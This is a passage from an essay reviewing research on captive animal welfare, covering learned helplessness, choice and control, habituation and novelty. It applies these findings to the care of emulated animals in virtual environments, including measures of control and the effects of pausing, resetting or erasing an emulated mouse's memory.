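Human helplessness also depends on how people explain their lack of control. Tafet and Ortiz Alonso describe three distinctions: whether the cause lies in the person or the situation, whether it is lasting or temporary, and whether it affects everything or one area of life. Someone who blames a failed test on a noisy room has little reason to give up on the next one. They also propose that people could learn a general sense of control, which might help treat depression. This is a plausible extension of immunization but still a hypothesis.

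### Do barren cages make animals helpless?

In *Choice and control for animals in captivity*, Kurtycz (2015) cautiously makes the common claim that captive animals "may develop learned helplessness" because they have much less control over their lives than wild ones.

A barren cage does not closely resemble the yoked dog's hammock. The dog kept receiving shocks that it could do nothing to stop, while the main problem in a barren cage is that very little happens. In the table of levers, the dog's situation is like the second row, with shocks ending instead of seeds arriving, and the barren cage is like the last row. The contingency is zero in both, but the experiments tested only the situation in the second row. A caged mouse also keeps some control, since it can eat when it is hungry and choose where to sleep.

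The original theory made it easier to argue that a barren cage could cause helplessness. If animals became helpless by learning that their actions were useless, a cage in which actions achieved almost nothing might teach them that without any pain. On the revised theory, a lack of control does harm only when an aversive experience also lasts long enough to activate the raphe neurons. A barren cage might meet this condition, particularly if the animal is cold, frightened or unable to get away from an aggressive cage mate, but someone would have to show that it does. The classic effect is short-lived, but this is a weak objection because an animal lives in its cage every day, whereas a session of shocks ends.

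There is reasonable evidence that barren housing causes something like depression. *Can animals develop depression?* (2021) reviews research on stressed rats and on mice, pigs and other animals in barren housing, and finds "troubling evidence" that animals can become clinically depressed. In *Exploring the similarities between risk factors triggering depression in humans* (Schmitt, Finnegan and colleagues, 2024), 36 female mice lived for six weeks in either small, fairly barren cages or larger, highly enriched ones. Those in the barren cages spent significantly more time awake but motionless.

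Schmitt and colleagues did not vary control separately, so their results do not show that a lack of control caused the difference between mice in barren and enriched cages. The enriched cages had more space, more nesting material and a wheel. The researchers also picked up the mice from barren cages by the tail, which is stressful, and cleaned those cages three times as often. The mice could not prevent either, so uncontrollable events may explain some of the difference, but these events came from the handling and cleaning, not from the bareness of the cages.

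Schmitt and colleagues cite evidence that motionless mice also have a weaker preference for sugar. But in rats, shocks weaken this preference whether or not the animal can control them, so a weaker preference cannot be used as a sign of learned helplessness.

The best evidence that lost control can cause passivity without shock comes from zebrafish larvae. In *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, researchers held each fish in a gel with its tail free and projected moving stripes beneath it. Normally the stripes shifted when the fish swam, as they would if it were moving forward. When the researchers stopped the stripes from responding, the fish gave up. But it is sensible to stop doing something while it isn't working. The helpless dogs failed to escape even in a new place where escape was possible, and an experiment on barren housing would have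 to reproduce that failure to show learned helplessness.

One could do this with three groups of mice in otherwise identical cages. In the first group, each mouse could open a shelter, turn on a light or release a seed. Each mouse in the second group would be yoked to one in the first, so the same events would happen in its cage at the same times, whatever it did. The third group would experience none of these events. Later, in a different setting, all the mice would have to learn a fairly difficult way to escape something unpleasant, since rats usually show helplessness only when the task is hard.

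If only the first group learned well, the others would probably have failed because they lacked control. If the first two groups learned equally well and only the third failed, the bare cage would be a better explanation. Researchers could then check whether quietening the raphe neurons made the mice in bare cages less passive. Nobody appears to have run this experiment. Kurtycz describes a yoked study in which marmosets were calmer when they could control their own lighting, but this does not show that control protected them from helplessness.

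Learned helplessness is still a guess about why animals in barren cages become passive, and a wrong guess could lead a keeper to the wrong remedy. A machine that drops seeds on a timer would make a mouse's cage less empty but give the mouse no control over when the seeds came. A lever that switches a light on and off would give it control, but over something it might not care about.

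## Choice and control in everyday captive life

Few captive animals face shocks like those in the helplessness experiments. They could control more ordinary things, such as when they eat, how warm they are and who can see them. Experiments on this kind of control suggest that it is good for animals, or at least for monkeys. The evidence that animals value choice for its own sake is weaker.

### Choice, control, challenge and agency

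Englund and Cronin (2023), in *Choice, control, and animal welfare*, define choice as selecting among alternatives, and control as being able to predictably produce the results one wants. A challenge is an opportunity to reach a goal that takes some skill and focused attention.

An animal can have choice without control, as when a mouse has two levers that do nothing. If a single lever reliably turns on a heater, the mouse has control, but its only choice is whether to press. Having to learn a sequence of presses to turn on the heater adds a challenge, though a task far beyond an animal's ability may just make it frustrated or anxious.

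Agency is harder to define. Englund and Cronin follow the animal welfare scientists Marek Špinka and Françoise Wemelsfelder, who define it as engaging successfully with the environment beyond meeting immediate needs, for example by building skills or gathering information. Englund and Cronin propose that agency requires both control and challenges the animal can overcome. In *The agency domain and behavioral interactions*, Littlewood, Heslop and Cobb (2023) define agency more broadly, as any voluntary, self-generated and goal-directed behaviour that an animal is motivated to perform. A mouse running from a cat exercises agency only on the broader definition.

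Littlewood and colleagues adopt Špinka's four levels of agency. Passive agency consists of reflexes. Action-driven agency meets present needs, such as finding food or escaping. Competence-building agency includes the exploration, play and learning that prepare an animal for later, and aspirational agency involves long-term plans, for which there is less evidence in nonhuman animals. They want inspectors to assess competence-building agency under the Five Domains Model, a framework that infers an animal's feelings from its nutrition, surroundings, health and interactions. Here, "agency" refers to competence-building agency.

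An animal can also exercise control by declining to take part. A dog that walks away from a toy has control if walking away ends the interaction.

### Noise, treats and heat lamps

In *The effects of control over high intensity noise on plasma cortisol levels* (1976), Hanson, Larson and Snowdon exposed rhesus monkeys to loud noise. Monkeys that could control the noise by pressing a lever had about as much cortisol, a stress hormone, as monkeys that heard no noise. Monkeys without control had significantly more cortisol and spent less time in social contact.

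Control over shock does not have this effect on the hormones of male rats. Noise may be mild enough for control to remove most of the stress. People respond to noise much as the monkeys did. In *Controllable and uncontrollable stress in humans*, ten volunteers heard 100-decibel noise on two days, once with control over it and once without. Without control, they felt more helpless, tense and unhappy, and had more of the hormone that triggers the release of cortisol.

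Both experiments concern control over something unpleasant. *Control and Early Socioemotional Development* (Mineka, Gunnar and Champoux, 1986) describes an experiment on whether control over pleasant things also matters. The researchers raised 20 infant rhesus monkeys in five groups of four. In two "master" groups, the infants could operate devices that delivered food, water and treats. Two yoked groups received the same things whenever the masters earned them, but their own devices did nothing. The fifth group lived in a standard laboratory cage without the devices or the variety of treats.

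The infants entered these cages in their second month, and testing began in the second half of their first year. Masters were less afraid than yoked infants of a mechanical toy robot and explored a playroom more. When the researchers separated the infants from their companions, masters coped better only if they could do something about it.

On most measures, the yoked infants did not differ from those in the standard cage. Mineka and colleagues concluded that gaining control had helped the masters, and that uncontrolled treats had not harmed the yoked infants. This fits the revised theory of helplessness better than the original one. It also suggests that adding treats on a timer may do little for an animal's confidence.

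The main weakness is that infants in the same cage influence each other, so with only two cages of masters and two of yoked infants, one unusually bold or timid group could have shifted the results. However, Joffe and colleagues reported in 1973 that rats raised with control over their food and lighting were also less fearful than yoked rats.

Control may matter most when an animal meets something new or difficult. In *Environmental Control, Social Context, and Individual Differences in Behavioral and Cortisol Responses*, Roma, Champoux and Suomi (2006) gave 12 infant monkeys treats for 12 weeks, either for pressing a lever or regardless of what they did. The infants that controlled their treats pressed the lever more, but their baseline cortisol was no different.

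The marmosets that controlled their own lighting come from a larger experiment, reported in Buchanan-Smith and Badihi's *The psychology of control* (2012). Twelve pairs of adult marmosets could switch on an extra light, which also gave off heat. Another 12 pairs were yoked to them, receiving the same light without controlling it, and 12 more had no extra light. Judging by the marmosets' activity and scent marking, the light and heat improved their welfare even when they had no control, but control had a greater effect than the light alone.

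### Do animals want choice for its own sake?

Choice may help an animal only by letting it get what it wants, or it may also be rewarding in itself, in which case even a choice between two equally good options would help.

Englund and Cronin cite a study of two polar bears as evidence for the second possibility. In *Issues of choice and control in the behaviour of a pair of captive polar bears*, Ross (2006) observed the siblings in a zoo before and after they gained access to their indoor dens. With access, they performed less stereotypic behaviour and played together more. According to Englund and Cronin, the bears spent only 2 per cent more of their time in the dens, so having the choice probably helped them more than the dens did.

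This does not follow, because an open den is also a refuge, which may have reassured the bears even when they stayed outside. To separate the effect of choice from that of refuge, a zoo would have to open a door to somewhere the bears had no use for. Ross also acknowledges that two bears are a small sample.

Dairy cattle are a somewhat better example. Wemelsfelder (2025), in *Animal agency*, reports that they show no clear preference for living indoors or outdoors but prefer to have the choice. Still, the choice may be valuable because a cow's needs change during the day. A cow that wants shade at noon and grass at dusk needs both places.

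Browning and Veit (2021), in *Freedom and Animal Welfare*, describe experiments in which monkeys given a light switch brightened a dim enclosure and dimmed a bright one. Rats and mice gave similar results. The animals seem to have wanted to change the light more than to have any particular level of it. Many animals also choose to work for food when the same food is available free, a behaviour called contrafreeloading. Browning and Veit consider that these animals may enjoy control, but they may also just enjoy having something to do.

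The most careful test used six capuchins and five rhesus monkeys, which did four computer tasks for food pellets. Before each round, they picked one of two icons, which determined whether they or the computer chose the order of the tasks.

When the computer used a random order, all 11 monkeys eventually preferred to choose, perhaps partly because a random order can put a slow task first and delay the food. When the computer instead copied the order the monkey had last chosen, choosing changed almost nothing, and at first no monkey preferred to choose. After the monkeys had experienced random orders, the researchers repeated this comparison with three new pairs of icons. By the third pair, four of the five rhesus monkeys preferred to choose, but none of the capuchins did, although two had with the second pair. No monkey preferred to have the order set for it.

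Englund and Cronin's claim that the monkeys kept their preference for choice even when the computer copied their order is roughly true of the rhesus monkeys but not of the capuchins. Some monkeys apparently like choosing for its own sake, but the effect is fragile and took thousands of trials to appear. These monkeys could also stop working whenever they liked, so they already had a good deal of control.

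### Gaps in the evidence

Most subjects in this research are primates. Englund and Cronin point out that primates eat varied diets and live in complicated groups, which could make them unusually sensitive to choice. Alternatively, researchers may just find it easier to think of choices for a monkey than for a lizard. A species' way of life probably matters too, and animals that range widely may need control most.

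Nobody knows how many options are best. Each extra option is probably worth less than the last, and research on people suggests that too many can lead to worse decisions. We don't know whether the same is true of animals, such as a mouse with many tunnels to choose from.

The effects of losing a choice are also unclear. Some of Hanson and colleagues' monkeys had control over the noise and then lost it. They had raised cortisol, as did monkeys that never had control, and they also became more aggressive. Badihi, Morris and Buchanan-Smith (2007), in *The effects of increased space, complexity and choice, together with their loss*, warn that losing a larger and more complex enclosure may have harmed the one marmoset family they studied.

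In the immunization experiments, by contrast, earlier control protected dogs and rats. The two findings may be compatible, because immunization concerns how an animal behaves after the uncontrollable events are over, while Hanson and colleagues measured how the monkeys responded to losing control of the noise. An animal could be upset by the loss and still be more resilient afterwards.

Despite these uncertainties, zoos treat choice as part of good care, but they offer less of it than they could. Neufuss, Pullen and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and validating a holistic welfare assessment tool for zoo-housed great apes*, surveyed seven zoos in Britain and Ireland. All seven thought their chimpanzees could choose whether to be alone or in company. None thought the chimpanzees could always reach every area they liked, and six fed them at the same times every day.

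### The case for agency in a virtual environment

An emulated animal could have plenty of virtual food and still have no say in when it eats. The argument that its environment should offer agency is an inference from the animal research, and has six premises:

1. The emulation has a mind and can fare well or badly.
2. Animals like the original fare better when outcomes that matter to them depend on what they do, even if the outcomes themselves stay the same.
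3. They also benefit from challenges they can learn to meet.
4. The emulation reproduces the processes that produce these benefits.
5. The benefits do not depend on the surroundings being physical.
6. Whoever runs an emulation that can fare well or badly should give it what it needs to fare well, unless the cost is unreasonable.

If all six are true, the operator should let the emulated animal control some of the outcomes that matter to it, and should give it things to learn that it is free to ignore.

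The experiments with yoked animals support the claim that control itself is beneficial. This evidence would be fairly direct for an emulated rhesus monkey, but the evidence for an emulated mouse is much weaker because it comes mostly from rats given shocks and mice that operate light switches.

The evidence that challenge benefits animals is weaker still. Contrafreeloading shows that animals will take on work they could avoid. Duncan and Pillay found that training and cognitive tasks scored well in primates, but these programmes also supplied food or company. An operator who has to choose should therefore probably provide control over food, warmth and shelter before designing puzzles. Littlewood and colleagues add that a hungry or frightened animal is unlikely to take much interest in puzzles.

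To reproduce these benefits, the emulation would have to detect that its actions make a difference, and without plasticity it could not build skills.

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that gives its user a pleasant life in which every achievement is an illusion. Many people say they would refuse to enter it, and those who doubt that virtual control is worth having may have it in mind. Browning and Veit doubt that such thought experiments show much about animals, most of which probably have no concept of freedom or of an authentic life.

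The comparison is also imperfect because, in the machine, the user's efforts have no real connection to the successes that follow. When an emulated mouse digs a virtual burrow, its digging creates a place where it can then sleep. The operator could not easily fake this kind of control, because if a heater comes on whenever the mouse presses a lever, the mouse does control the heater.

### Two ways to measure control

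An operator who accepts this argument needs some way to check how much control an environment gives. One approach is to extend contingency from a single outcome to everything the animal cares about:

Average control = w₁|c₁| + w₂|c₂| + … + wₙ|cₙ|

Here *c* is the contingency of each outcome on the act that affects it most, and *w* is a weight for how much the outcome matters to the animal, with the weights adding up to 1. The vertical bars remove minus signs because an animal that can prevent an outcome also has control over it.

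Suppose food has a weight of 0.5 for a mouse, warmth 0.3 and a hiding place 0.2. The mouse has a food lever with a contingency of 0.8, cannot affect the temperature, and can always reach its hiding place. Its average control is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. A heater it could always switch on and off would raise this to 0.9. A switch for a coloured light it does not care about would add nothing.

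The weights are hard to determine. The time an animal spends on something is a poor guide to them. Englund and Cronin describe mink that spent 300 per cent more time in nest boxes than in swimming baths, but worked much harder to reach the baths. Their cortisol rose only when they lost access to the baths. How hard an animal will work for something is therefore a better basis for the weights, though measuring this takes a separate experiment for each outcome.

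In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv propose a measure that needs no weights. Empowerment is the most information, in bits, that an animal's later sensations could carry about which actions it took. A later survey, *Empowerment: An Introduction* (2013), describes it as how much an agent can "reliably and perceptibly influence the world".

For a set of actions *a* and later sensations *s*, the information is:

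I = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂[p(s|a) / p(s)]

Here, *p(a)* is the probability that the animal takes an action, *p(s|a)* is the probability of a sensation after that action, and *p(s)* is the overall probability of that sensation. The sum covers every pair of action and sensation. Empowerment is the largest value of *I* over all possible choices of *p(a)*.

Suppose a mouse must go through one of four doors, each leading to a place that looks and smells different. If it uses each door a quarter of the time, *p(s|a)* is 1 for the matching place and *p(s)* is 1/4. Their ratio is 4, and the base-2 logarithm of 4 is 2, so the mouse has 2 bits of empowerment. If all four doors open into the same bare room, *p(s)* is also 1, so the logarithm is 0 and the mouse has 0 bits, however many doors there are. If two doors lead to one place and two to another, it has 1 bit, because actions with the same effect count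 as one.

Unreliable results lower the figure. If pressing a lever brings a seed nine times in ten, and seeds otherwise arrive one time in ten, the figure is about 0.53 bits, and it falls to 0 if pressing the lever makes no difference.

Klyubin and colleagues also calculate empowerment over several steps. They simulated an agent on a grid with a signal at its centre, which the agent could sense in 16 directions. Near the centre, the agent's empowerment over four moves was 4 bits, the most its sensor allowed. Further out it was only 2.8 bits, because four moves there could not change the direction of the signal as much. An animal's empowerment can therefore differ between parts of the same environment.

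The two measures can disagree, as these versions of the four doors show:

| What the doors do | Empowerment | Contingency over what matters |
|---|---|---|
| Lead to food, water, a nest and a wheel | 2 bits | High |
| Lead to one of those places at random | 0 bits | None |
| Turn on four different coloured lights | 2 bits | None, if the mouse does not care about lights |
| Lead to four different kinds of pain | 2 bits | High for each kind of pain, none for avoiding pain |

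Klyubin and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment does not depend on usefulness. In their example, an animal that can produce a flash of light in a dark place gains empowerment even if the flash is of no use to it. Average control leaves out trivial switches like this only if someone has set the weights correctly.

Neither measure handles bad options well. A mouse that can choose which pain to suffer gets 2 bits of empowerment, and it could also score high on average control if the operator lists each pain as a separate outcome. The operator would first have to check that the options include something good and that the mouse can avoid the bad ones.

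In a detailed virtual environment, a mouse in a bare box could also score highly on empowerment just by looking around, because every turn of its head changes what its simulated eyes receive. The calculation would have to use broader categories, such as being warm, fed or hidden, and choosing those categories would again require deciding what matters to the mouse.

Both measures also count control that the animal has not discovered. A mouse that has never touched the food lever gets the same score as one that uses it every day, though it may get none of the benefit. The measures are therefore more useful for detecting an environment without control than for ranking good environments. An operator who tried to maximise either one could end up adding many trivial controls, such as light switches.

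### What only the operator controls

The emulated mouse's actions don't normally affect whether the operator pauses it, resets it to a saved state or copies it. Wemelsfelder makes a similar point about farms, where digital devices can give animals more freedom but people still decide the limits of that freedom. Unlike the operator, though, a farmer can't return an animal to an earlier state.

Pausing is probably the least worrying of these powers. If the operator stops the mouse and its surroundings together and restarts them in the same state, the mouse does not experience the gap and finds nothing changed. If only the mouse is paused, it may find its food gone or its companions moved. It could also miss the result of pressing a lever just before the pause. Frequent pauses of this kind would weaken the connection between what the mouse does and what happens next.

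The effects of a reset depend on what the operator resets. If the operator resets only the surroundings, the mouse may build a nest every evening and find it gone every morning. It would remember having control and losing it, like the more aggressive monkeys in Hanson and colleagues' study.

If the operator also resets the mouse, it cannot miss the nest, but it loses every skill it learned after the saved state. A mouse reset each night could never become more skilled. Whether this is bad for the mouse depends on what welfare includes. If only feelings count, a good day that repeats forever may be no worse than a series of equally good days. If developing skills is good for the mouse in itself, it loses something even though it can't notice the loss.

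Copying an emulated mouse changes the original's experience only if the copy enters the same environment. Both mice would then remember building the same nest, and neither could control it as the original did before. In separate environments, each could have as much control as the original had, but the operator would have another animal to look after.

An emulated mouse could not understand being paused or copied well enough to consent, but it might still have some control over the timing. Littlewood and colleagues describe how trainers teach dogs to rest their chin on something to show that a procedure may begin, and to lift their chin when they want the procedure to stop. An operator could similarly wait to pause an emulated mouse until it had gone into its nest to sleep, and could leave the nest as the mouse had built it.

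## Habituation and the need for novelty

An animal can have full control over an object and still lose interest in it. A sea lion that is fascinated by a ball on Monday may ignore it by Friday, even though it can still push the ball wherever it likes. Captive animals seem to need some novelty, but they also need much of their home to stay the same.

### What habituation is

Habituation is the decline of a response to a stimulus that keeps recurring without consequence. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, describe it as learning to ignore irrelevant stimuli, which make up most of what reaches the senses. This is usually helpful, since a mouse that could not habituate would jump at every footstep in the corridor.

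An animal can lose interest in enrichment for reasons other than habituation. Suppose a bear stops working at a puzzle feeder after twenty minutes. If it is tired, it will probably ignore other strenuous activities too. If it is full, it will turn down the same food in a bowl. If the feeder is empty, the bear may have learned that working at it no longer produces food, which psychologists call extinction. If it has mastered the puzzle, it may need a harder one. Habituation is the most likely explanation if the bear is rested and hungry, the feeder still contains food, and the bear immediately starts working at a different feeder of the same difficulty.

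According to *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, a habituated response recovers at least somewhat when the stimulus is withheld, but it declines faster after each round of repetition and rest. Putting a toy away for a while should therefore renew an animal's interest in it, though perhaps a little less well each time.

A change of stimulus can also revive interest. Pullen, Merrill and Bradshaw (2012), in *Habituation and Dishabituation During Object Play in Kennel-Housed Dogs*, let dogs tire of one toy and offered them a second. It made no difference whether the second toy came ten seconds or 15 minutes later. Dissegna and colleagues add that habituation can be specific to the place where it happened, so moving an object might sometimes help.

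### How quickly interest fades

In *Keeping Environmental Enrichment Enriching*, Kuczaj, Lacinak and colleagues (2002) studied 16 animals, including dolphins, otters, sea lions, a polar bear and two parrots, at two marine parks. Each animal received an unfamiliar object, such as a tractor tyre for the bear. It had the object for two one-hour sessions, three days apart. About three weeks later, it had the same object for another two hours, split into 15 sessions of one to 15 minutes. Once a minute, the researchers recorded whether the animal was touching the object.

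In the long sessions, contact fell within the first hour. It rose again after the three-day gap, but not to its original level, and then fell further. Three weeks later it had returned to about its original level, and it stayed fairly high throughout the short sessions. Thirteen of the 16 animals touched their object more in the short sessions than in the long ones. Throughout the study, the walrus took little interest in his barrel, while one otter stayed keen on its chew toy.

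Every animal had the long sessions first, so the object was already familiar when the short sessions began. This probably reduced the measured benefit of short sessions. A more serious problem is that the short sessions were also irregular, so the experiment cannot show whether brevity or unpredictability kept the animals interested. No short session lasted long enough for interest to fade as it did late in the long ones. Kuczaj and colleagues also measured only contact, so their suggestion that variable schedules reduce stereotypic behaviour goes beyond their data.

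Cattle lose interest in objects too. *Comparing the use of different environmental enrichment items by Hereford-Holstein cattle* (Smith-Langridge, Jinks and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-week study of steers in pens of four. Each pen had a hanging ball, rope, empty chemical drum or net of hay, and the researchers moved the items between pens every week. Interactions still fell over the course of the study. The hay net, which staff refilled every morning, held the animals' interest best.

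Counting interactions can exaggerate habituation. In *Behavioural Engagement of Holstein Friesian Dairy Cattle with Different Mounting Techniques*, cows visited salt licks significantly less often in the fourth week than in the first, but they ate about 5 kg more salt and a larger share of the herd used the licks. The cows may just have been making fewer, longer visits.

### What keeps an object interesting

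Tarou and Bashaw (2007), in *Maximizing the Effectiveness of Environmental Enrichment*, use learning theory to predict which enrichment items will hold an animal's interest. They expect items that deliver something else, such as food or company, to hold interest for longer than items that are rewarding only to use, such as a ball. They recommend presenting a ball less often, withholding it for a time or altering it. For feeders, they recommend using better food, making it harder to get, and not rewarding every attempt once the animal has learned what to do. They also advise against offering a feeder just after a meal or leaving it in place when it is empty.

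The hay net fits these predictions, but Tarou and Bashaw say that many of them still need testing. Items that respond to the animal may also hold its interest for longer. *Control and complexity in novel object enrichment* proposes that complexity and controllability make new objects enriching, but acknowledges that little is known about which properties matter. An animal takes longer to get used to an object that responds differently to different handling than to one that just hangs there. The same should be true of objects an animal can destroy, because shredding a box, for example, changes it.

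Rotation is the usual remedy in laboratories. *A Scoping Review of Preclinical Environmental Enrichment Protocols in Models of Poststroke* found that 80 per cent of the rodent studies it covered made changes every week, averaging 3.3 changes. These figures describe common practice and give no reason to think that 3.3 changes are better than one. Khalil describes an experiment in which rats spent only three hours a week in an enriched cage for 18 months, with the objects rearranged each time to prevent habituation. The rats had more new neurons in old age, so enrichment does not have to be constant to affect the brain.

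The best recent evidence that rotating enrichment items improves welfare comes from Groneberg, Hoppe and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of regularly changing enrichment on the cognitive judgement bias*. They kept 21 female rats in large, well-furnished cages. They left the furnishings unchanged for ten rats and, for the other 11, swapped some items twice a week for about five months from a stock of 12. They then gave all the rats a judgement-bias test, in which one grade of sandpaper meant a large reward, another a small one, and the grades in between were ambiguous.

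Rats in changing cages were more likely to treat the middle grade of sandpaper as a sign of the large reward, which suggests a better mood. The items soon became familiar, so new combinations of them were apparently enough to produce this effect. But the groups did not differ on the other two intermediate grades, there were only three cages of each kind, and the experimenter knew which group each rat was in. Rats from the unchanging cages might also have been warier of unfamiliar sandpaper, although Groneberg and colleagues think this unlikely because both groups decided quickly.

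### Mink that investigated everything

Losing interest in one toy matters little if an animal has plenty of other things to do, but it may become bored if it has nothing else. *Rat boredom-like behaviour in a monotonous versus a varied foraging task* (Burn, Ng and Parker, 2025) defines boredom as an aversive state that occurs when stimulation is not relevant or varied enough to keep an individual at its best level of arousal. A bored animal wants almost anything different from what it has. It may become restless and try to escape, then become drowsy or still if that fails.

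Boredom is hard to tell from depression by looking at an animal in its cage, since both can leave it lying awake and motionless. Meagher and Mason (2012), in *Environmental Enrichment Reduces Signs of Boredom in Caged Mink*, distinguished them by how much interest mink take in different stimuli. An apathetic mink should take less interest in everything. A mink that can no longer feel pleasure should take less interest in rewards but respond normally to threats. A bored mink should take more interest in everything, including things it dislikes.

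Thirteen of their mink had spent about seven months in enriched housing like that in the mating experiment, a plain cage joined to a larger furnished one. The other 16 had only the plain cage. Over eight days the researchers presented ten stimuli. Some were unpleasant, such as puffs of air, the silhouette of an eagle and the glove handlers used for catching mink, and others had no obvious meaning, such as a plastic bottle and a scented candle. The most attractive was a moving toothbrush, which mink love to chase. On average the mink took 1.5 seconds to touch the toothbrush and 89 seconds to touch the glove.

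Mink from the plain cages were quicker to touch every kind of stimulus, including the unpleasant ones. They also spent longer looking at and touching the stimuli, although within individual categories the difference was significant only for ambiguous stimuli. They ate more treats but no more of their ordinary food, so hunger does not explain the result. They showed as many signs of fear as the enriched mink, so they weren't simply bolder.

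These results fit boredom much better than apathy or depression. The enriched mink may have been distracted by their enrichments, but Meagher and Mason reduced this problem by starting tests only when the mink were in the plain part of their housing. It is harder to show that the mink in plain cages felt bad. Curiosity is not unpleasant in itself, and Meagher and Mason acknowledge that they cannot be certain the mink felt as bored people do. Still, an animal that hurries to investigate a glove it associates with capture is probably deprived in some way.

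Mink that paced more were, if anything, less interested in the stimuli, so pacing did not indicate boredom. This would make sense if pacing itself provides some stimulation. Mink that spent more time lying awake showed more interest on some measures. Neither pattern was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but both are reasons not to assume that a motionless animal is depressed or that a pacing one is the most bored.

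Later evidence is encouraging but limited. Burn and colleagues cite a second study of mink with similar results, and one of laboratory ferrets that investigated more, screeched more and lay awake more when they missed their playtime. Their own experiment gave less clear results. Twenty rats dug for food in two sessions of ten two-minute trials, one with the same materials and flavour throughout and the other with different ones in every trial. By the end of the monotonous session, the rats touched a box they associated with going home about 3.4 times a minute, compared with 2.3 in the varied session. No other sign of boredom differed significantly, and the three rats that jumped out of the arena all did so in the varied session.

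### When new things are frightening

Animals often avoid new things, so changing everything as often as possible is not a safe way to prevent boredom. In *Preference for Familiar Versus Novel Stimuli*, Sheldon (1969) tested when they do this. She put each rat on a strange runway that led to two boxes, one containing an object from the rat's home cage and the other an object it had never seen. Each rat had one trial a day, with a different unfamiliar object each time.

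Sheldon's statistics imply that 52 of the 72 rats chose the familiar object on the first day. By the twelfth day the runway was familiar, and 48 of the 72 chose the new object. The preference had reversed after only about eight minutes on the runway, spread over many days. When she put half the rats in another strange place for an hour just before a later trial, those rats tended to go back to the familiar object.

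Rats therefore seem to prefer moderate novelty, and their response to a new object depends on how unfamiliar the rest of their surroundings are. Laboratory rats tolerate novelty unusually well, as Sheldon points out, so the right amount for a wild animal is probably lower.

Some experiments have found no benefit from change. *Variability of enriched environment does not enhance the enrichment effect* (Modlinska, Chrzanowska and Pisula, 2020) reports that enriched housing made rats less wary of new food, but that rearranging the objects every day did not reduce their wariness further. *Structural enrichment for laboratory mice* (Bohn, Bierbaum and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which rats did better with five different items that never changed than with five copies of one item that changed weekly. But in some weeks the rats with changing items had no shelter or nesting material,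 so the experiment was a poor test of novelty.

Predictability matters for events as well as objects. Bassett and Buchanan-Smith (2007) distinguish between events that come at fixed times and events that follow a reliable signal. Feeding animals at the same time every day may encourage them to pace beforehand, as many carnivores do. Feeding them at random times without warning gives them reason to react whenever they hear footsteps. Varying the time but always ringing a bell first may avoid both problems. If a reliable signal also precedes unpleasant events, the animal can relax when that signal is absent.

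But unpredictability is not always harmful. Groneberg and colleagues cite an experiment in which rats from unpredictable housing were more optimistic than those from predictable housing. *Towards a task to assess boredom-like states in pigs* quotes a researcher who argued in 1991 that boredom was the more obvious danger under the husbandry of the time.

### A stable core and a changing remainder

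The evidence on boredom and fear suggests that an animal needs some parts of its environment to stay the same, including its nest, its refuges and dependable access to food and water. It also needs the rest to change, and to be free to approach or avoid the parts that do.

Bohn and colleagues built housing of this kind for 18 pairs of mice. Each pair's home cage always held nesting material and a tunnel. A door to a second cage opened for about 90 minutes at a time, usually twice a day. The second cage held only bedding for some pairs, the same three items throughout for others, and three items that changed weekly for the rest. They chose this arrangement partly because mice may see a new object in the home cage as a threat, but their experiment did not test that idea.

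The mice spent more time in the furnished second cages than in the empty ones. Changing the furniture had little further effect. In only one of the five weeks, the third, mice with changing items spent more time in the second cage than mice with fixed items. Some items also stayed constant for Groneberg's rats. Every cage kept a hanging house, nesting material and gnawing blocks, while other shelters were added and removed.

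The case for a stable core environment is somewhat stronger than the case for constant change, at least for rodents in well-furnished cages. The changing part should be optional because nobody knows how much novelty a given animal wants, and an animal that wants little can then stay in the stable part.

Keepers should not replace an item just because it is old. Smith-Langridge and colleagues cite evidence that cattle never fully habituate to brushes, which relieve an itch that keeps coming back. A brush therefore belongs in the core of items that stay, while a rubber ball probably belongs among those that keepers replace.

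### What would count as new to an emulated mouse

An emulated mouse would also need novelty if it has a mind and enough plasticity to habituate. This is an inference from real animals.

Software could easily generate a different landscape every hour, but meadows that differ only in the colour of the grass may all seem the same to a mouse. Burn and colleagues changed the look, smell, taste and texture of their rats' task while leaving the work the same, and it made little difference. Groneberg's rats, however, seem to have benefited when familiar objects were rearranged. Neither experiment shows how much an environment has to change for an animal to benefit.

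To test whether a generated variant of an object is new to an emulated mouse, an operator could let the mouse explore the original until it lost interest, then present either the original again or the variant. If the mouse explored the variant no more than the original when shown again, the variant would not count as new, however different it looked to the programmer. Too much novelty would also be a mistake, because a mouse that woke every day in an entirely new world would always be in the position of Sheldon's rats on their first day.

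Changes to the mouse's surroundings also have to be scheduled in the mouse's time. If the emulation and its surroundings run at *k* times normal speed, the operator has to divide the interval between changes by *k*. At 20 times normal speed, a week passes for the mouse in 168 ÷ 20 = 8.4 hours, so a weekly change is due about three times a day. If staff leave the program running over a 48-hour weekend, the mouse spends 40 days with the same objects, so the changes would have to be automatic.

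This calculation gives how much time the mouse lives through, which may differ from how long it feels. Bored people often find that time drags, and *Bored at home?* suggests testing for the same effect in animals by training them to expect a reward after a fixed delay. If monotony makes time drag for mice too, 40 days would underestimate how long that weekend feels.

### Erasing the memory of old things

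An operator could also keep the same objects and erase the mouse's memory of them. The objects would be new to the mouse each time, so it would not habituate to them faster, as it does under ordinary rotation.

Whether erasing an emulated mouse's memory would relieve its boredom depends partly on when the operator does it. Suppose the mouse gets bored with a set of objects after five days, and the operator erases its memory every seven days. The mouse is then bored for two days in every seven, for as long as the emulation runs. Erasure removes the memory of those days, but they were still unpleasant. It also hides the problem, because anyone who tested the mouse soon after an erasure would find it curious and active.

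If the operator erased the memory on the fourth day, the mouse might never be bored. That would meet its need for novelty if it needs only the experience of finding something new. But, as with a nightly reset, the mouse would keep losing what it had learned by exploring. By contrast, a dolphin whose keeper puts a ball away for three weeks can find it interesting again without losing everything it has learned about balls.

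Erasing memories could also damage the stable core. If the operator restored the whole brain to an earlier state, the mouse could forget its nest as well as its toys, and a nest it does not recognise may not reassure it. The operator would have to remove the memories of the toys and keep those of the nest, which could be difficult if the same synapses store both, and making a new object would be much easier.

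## Why some species fare worse in captivity: ranging and brain size

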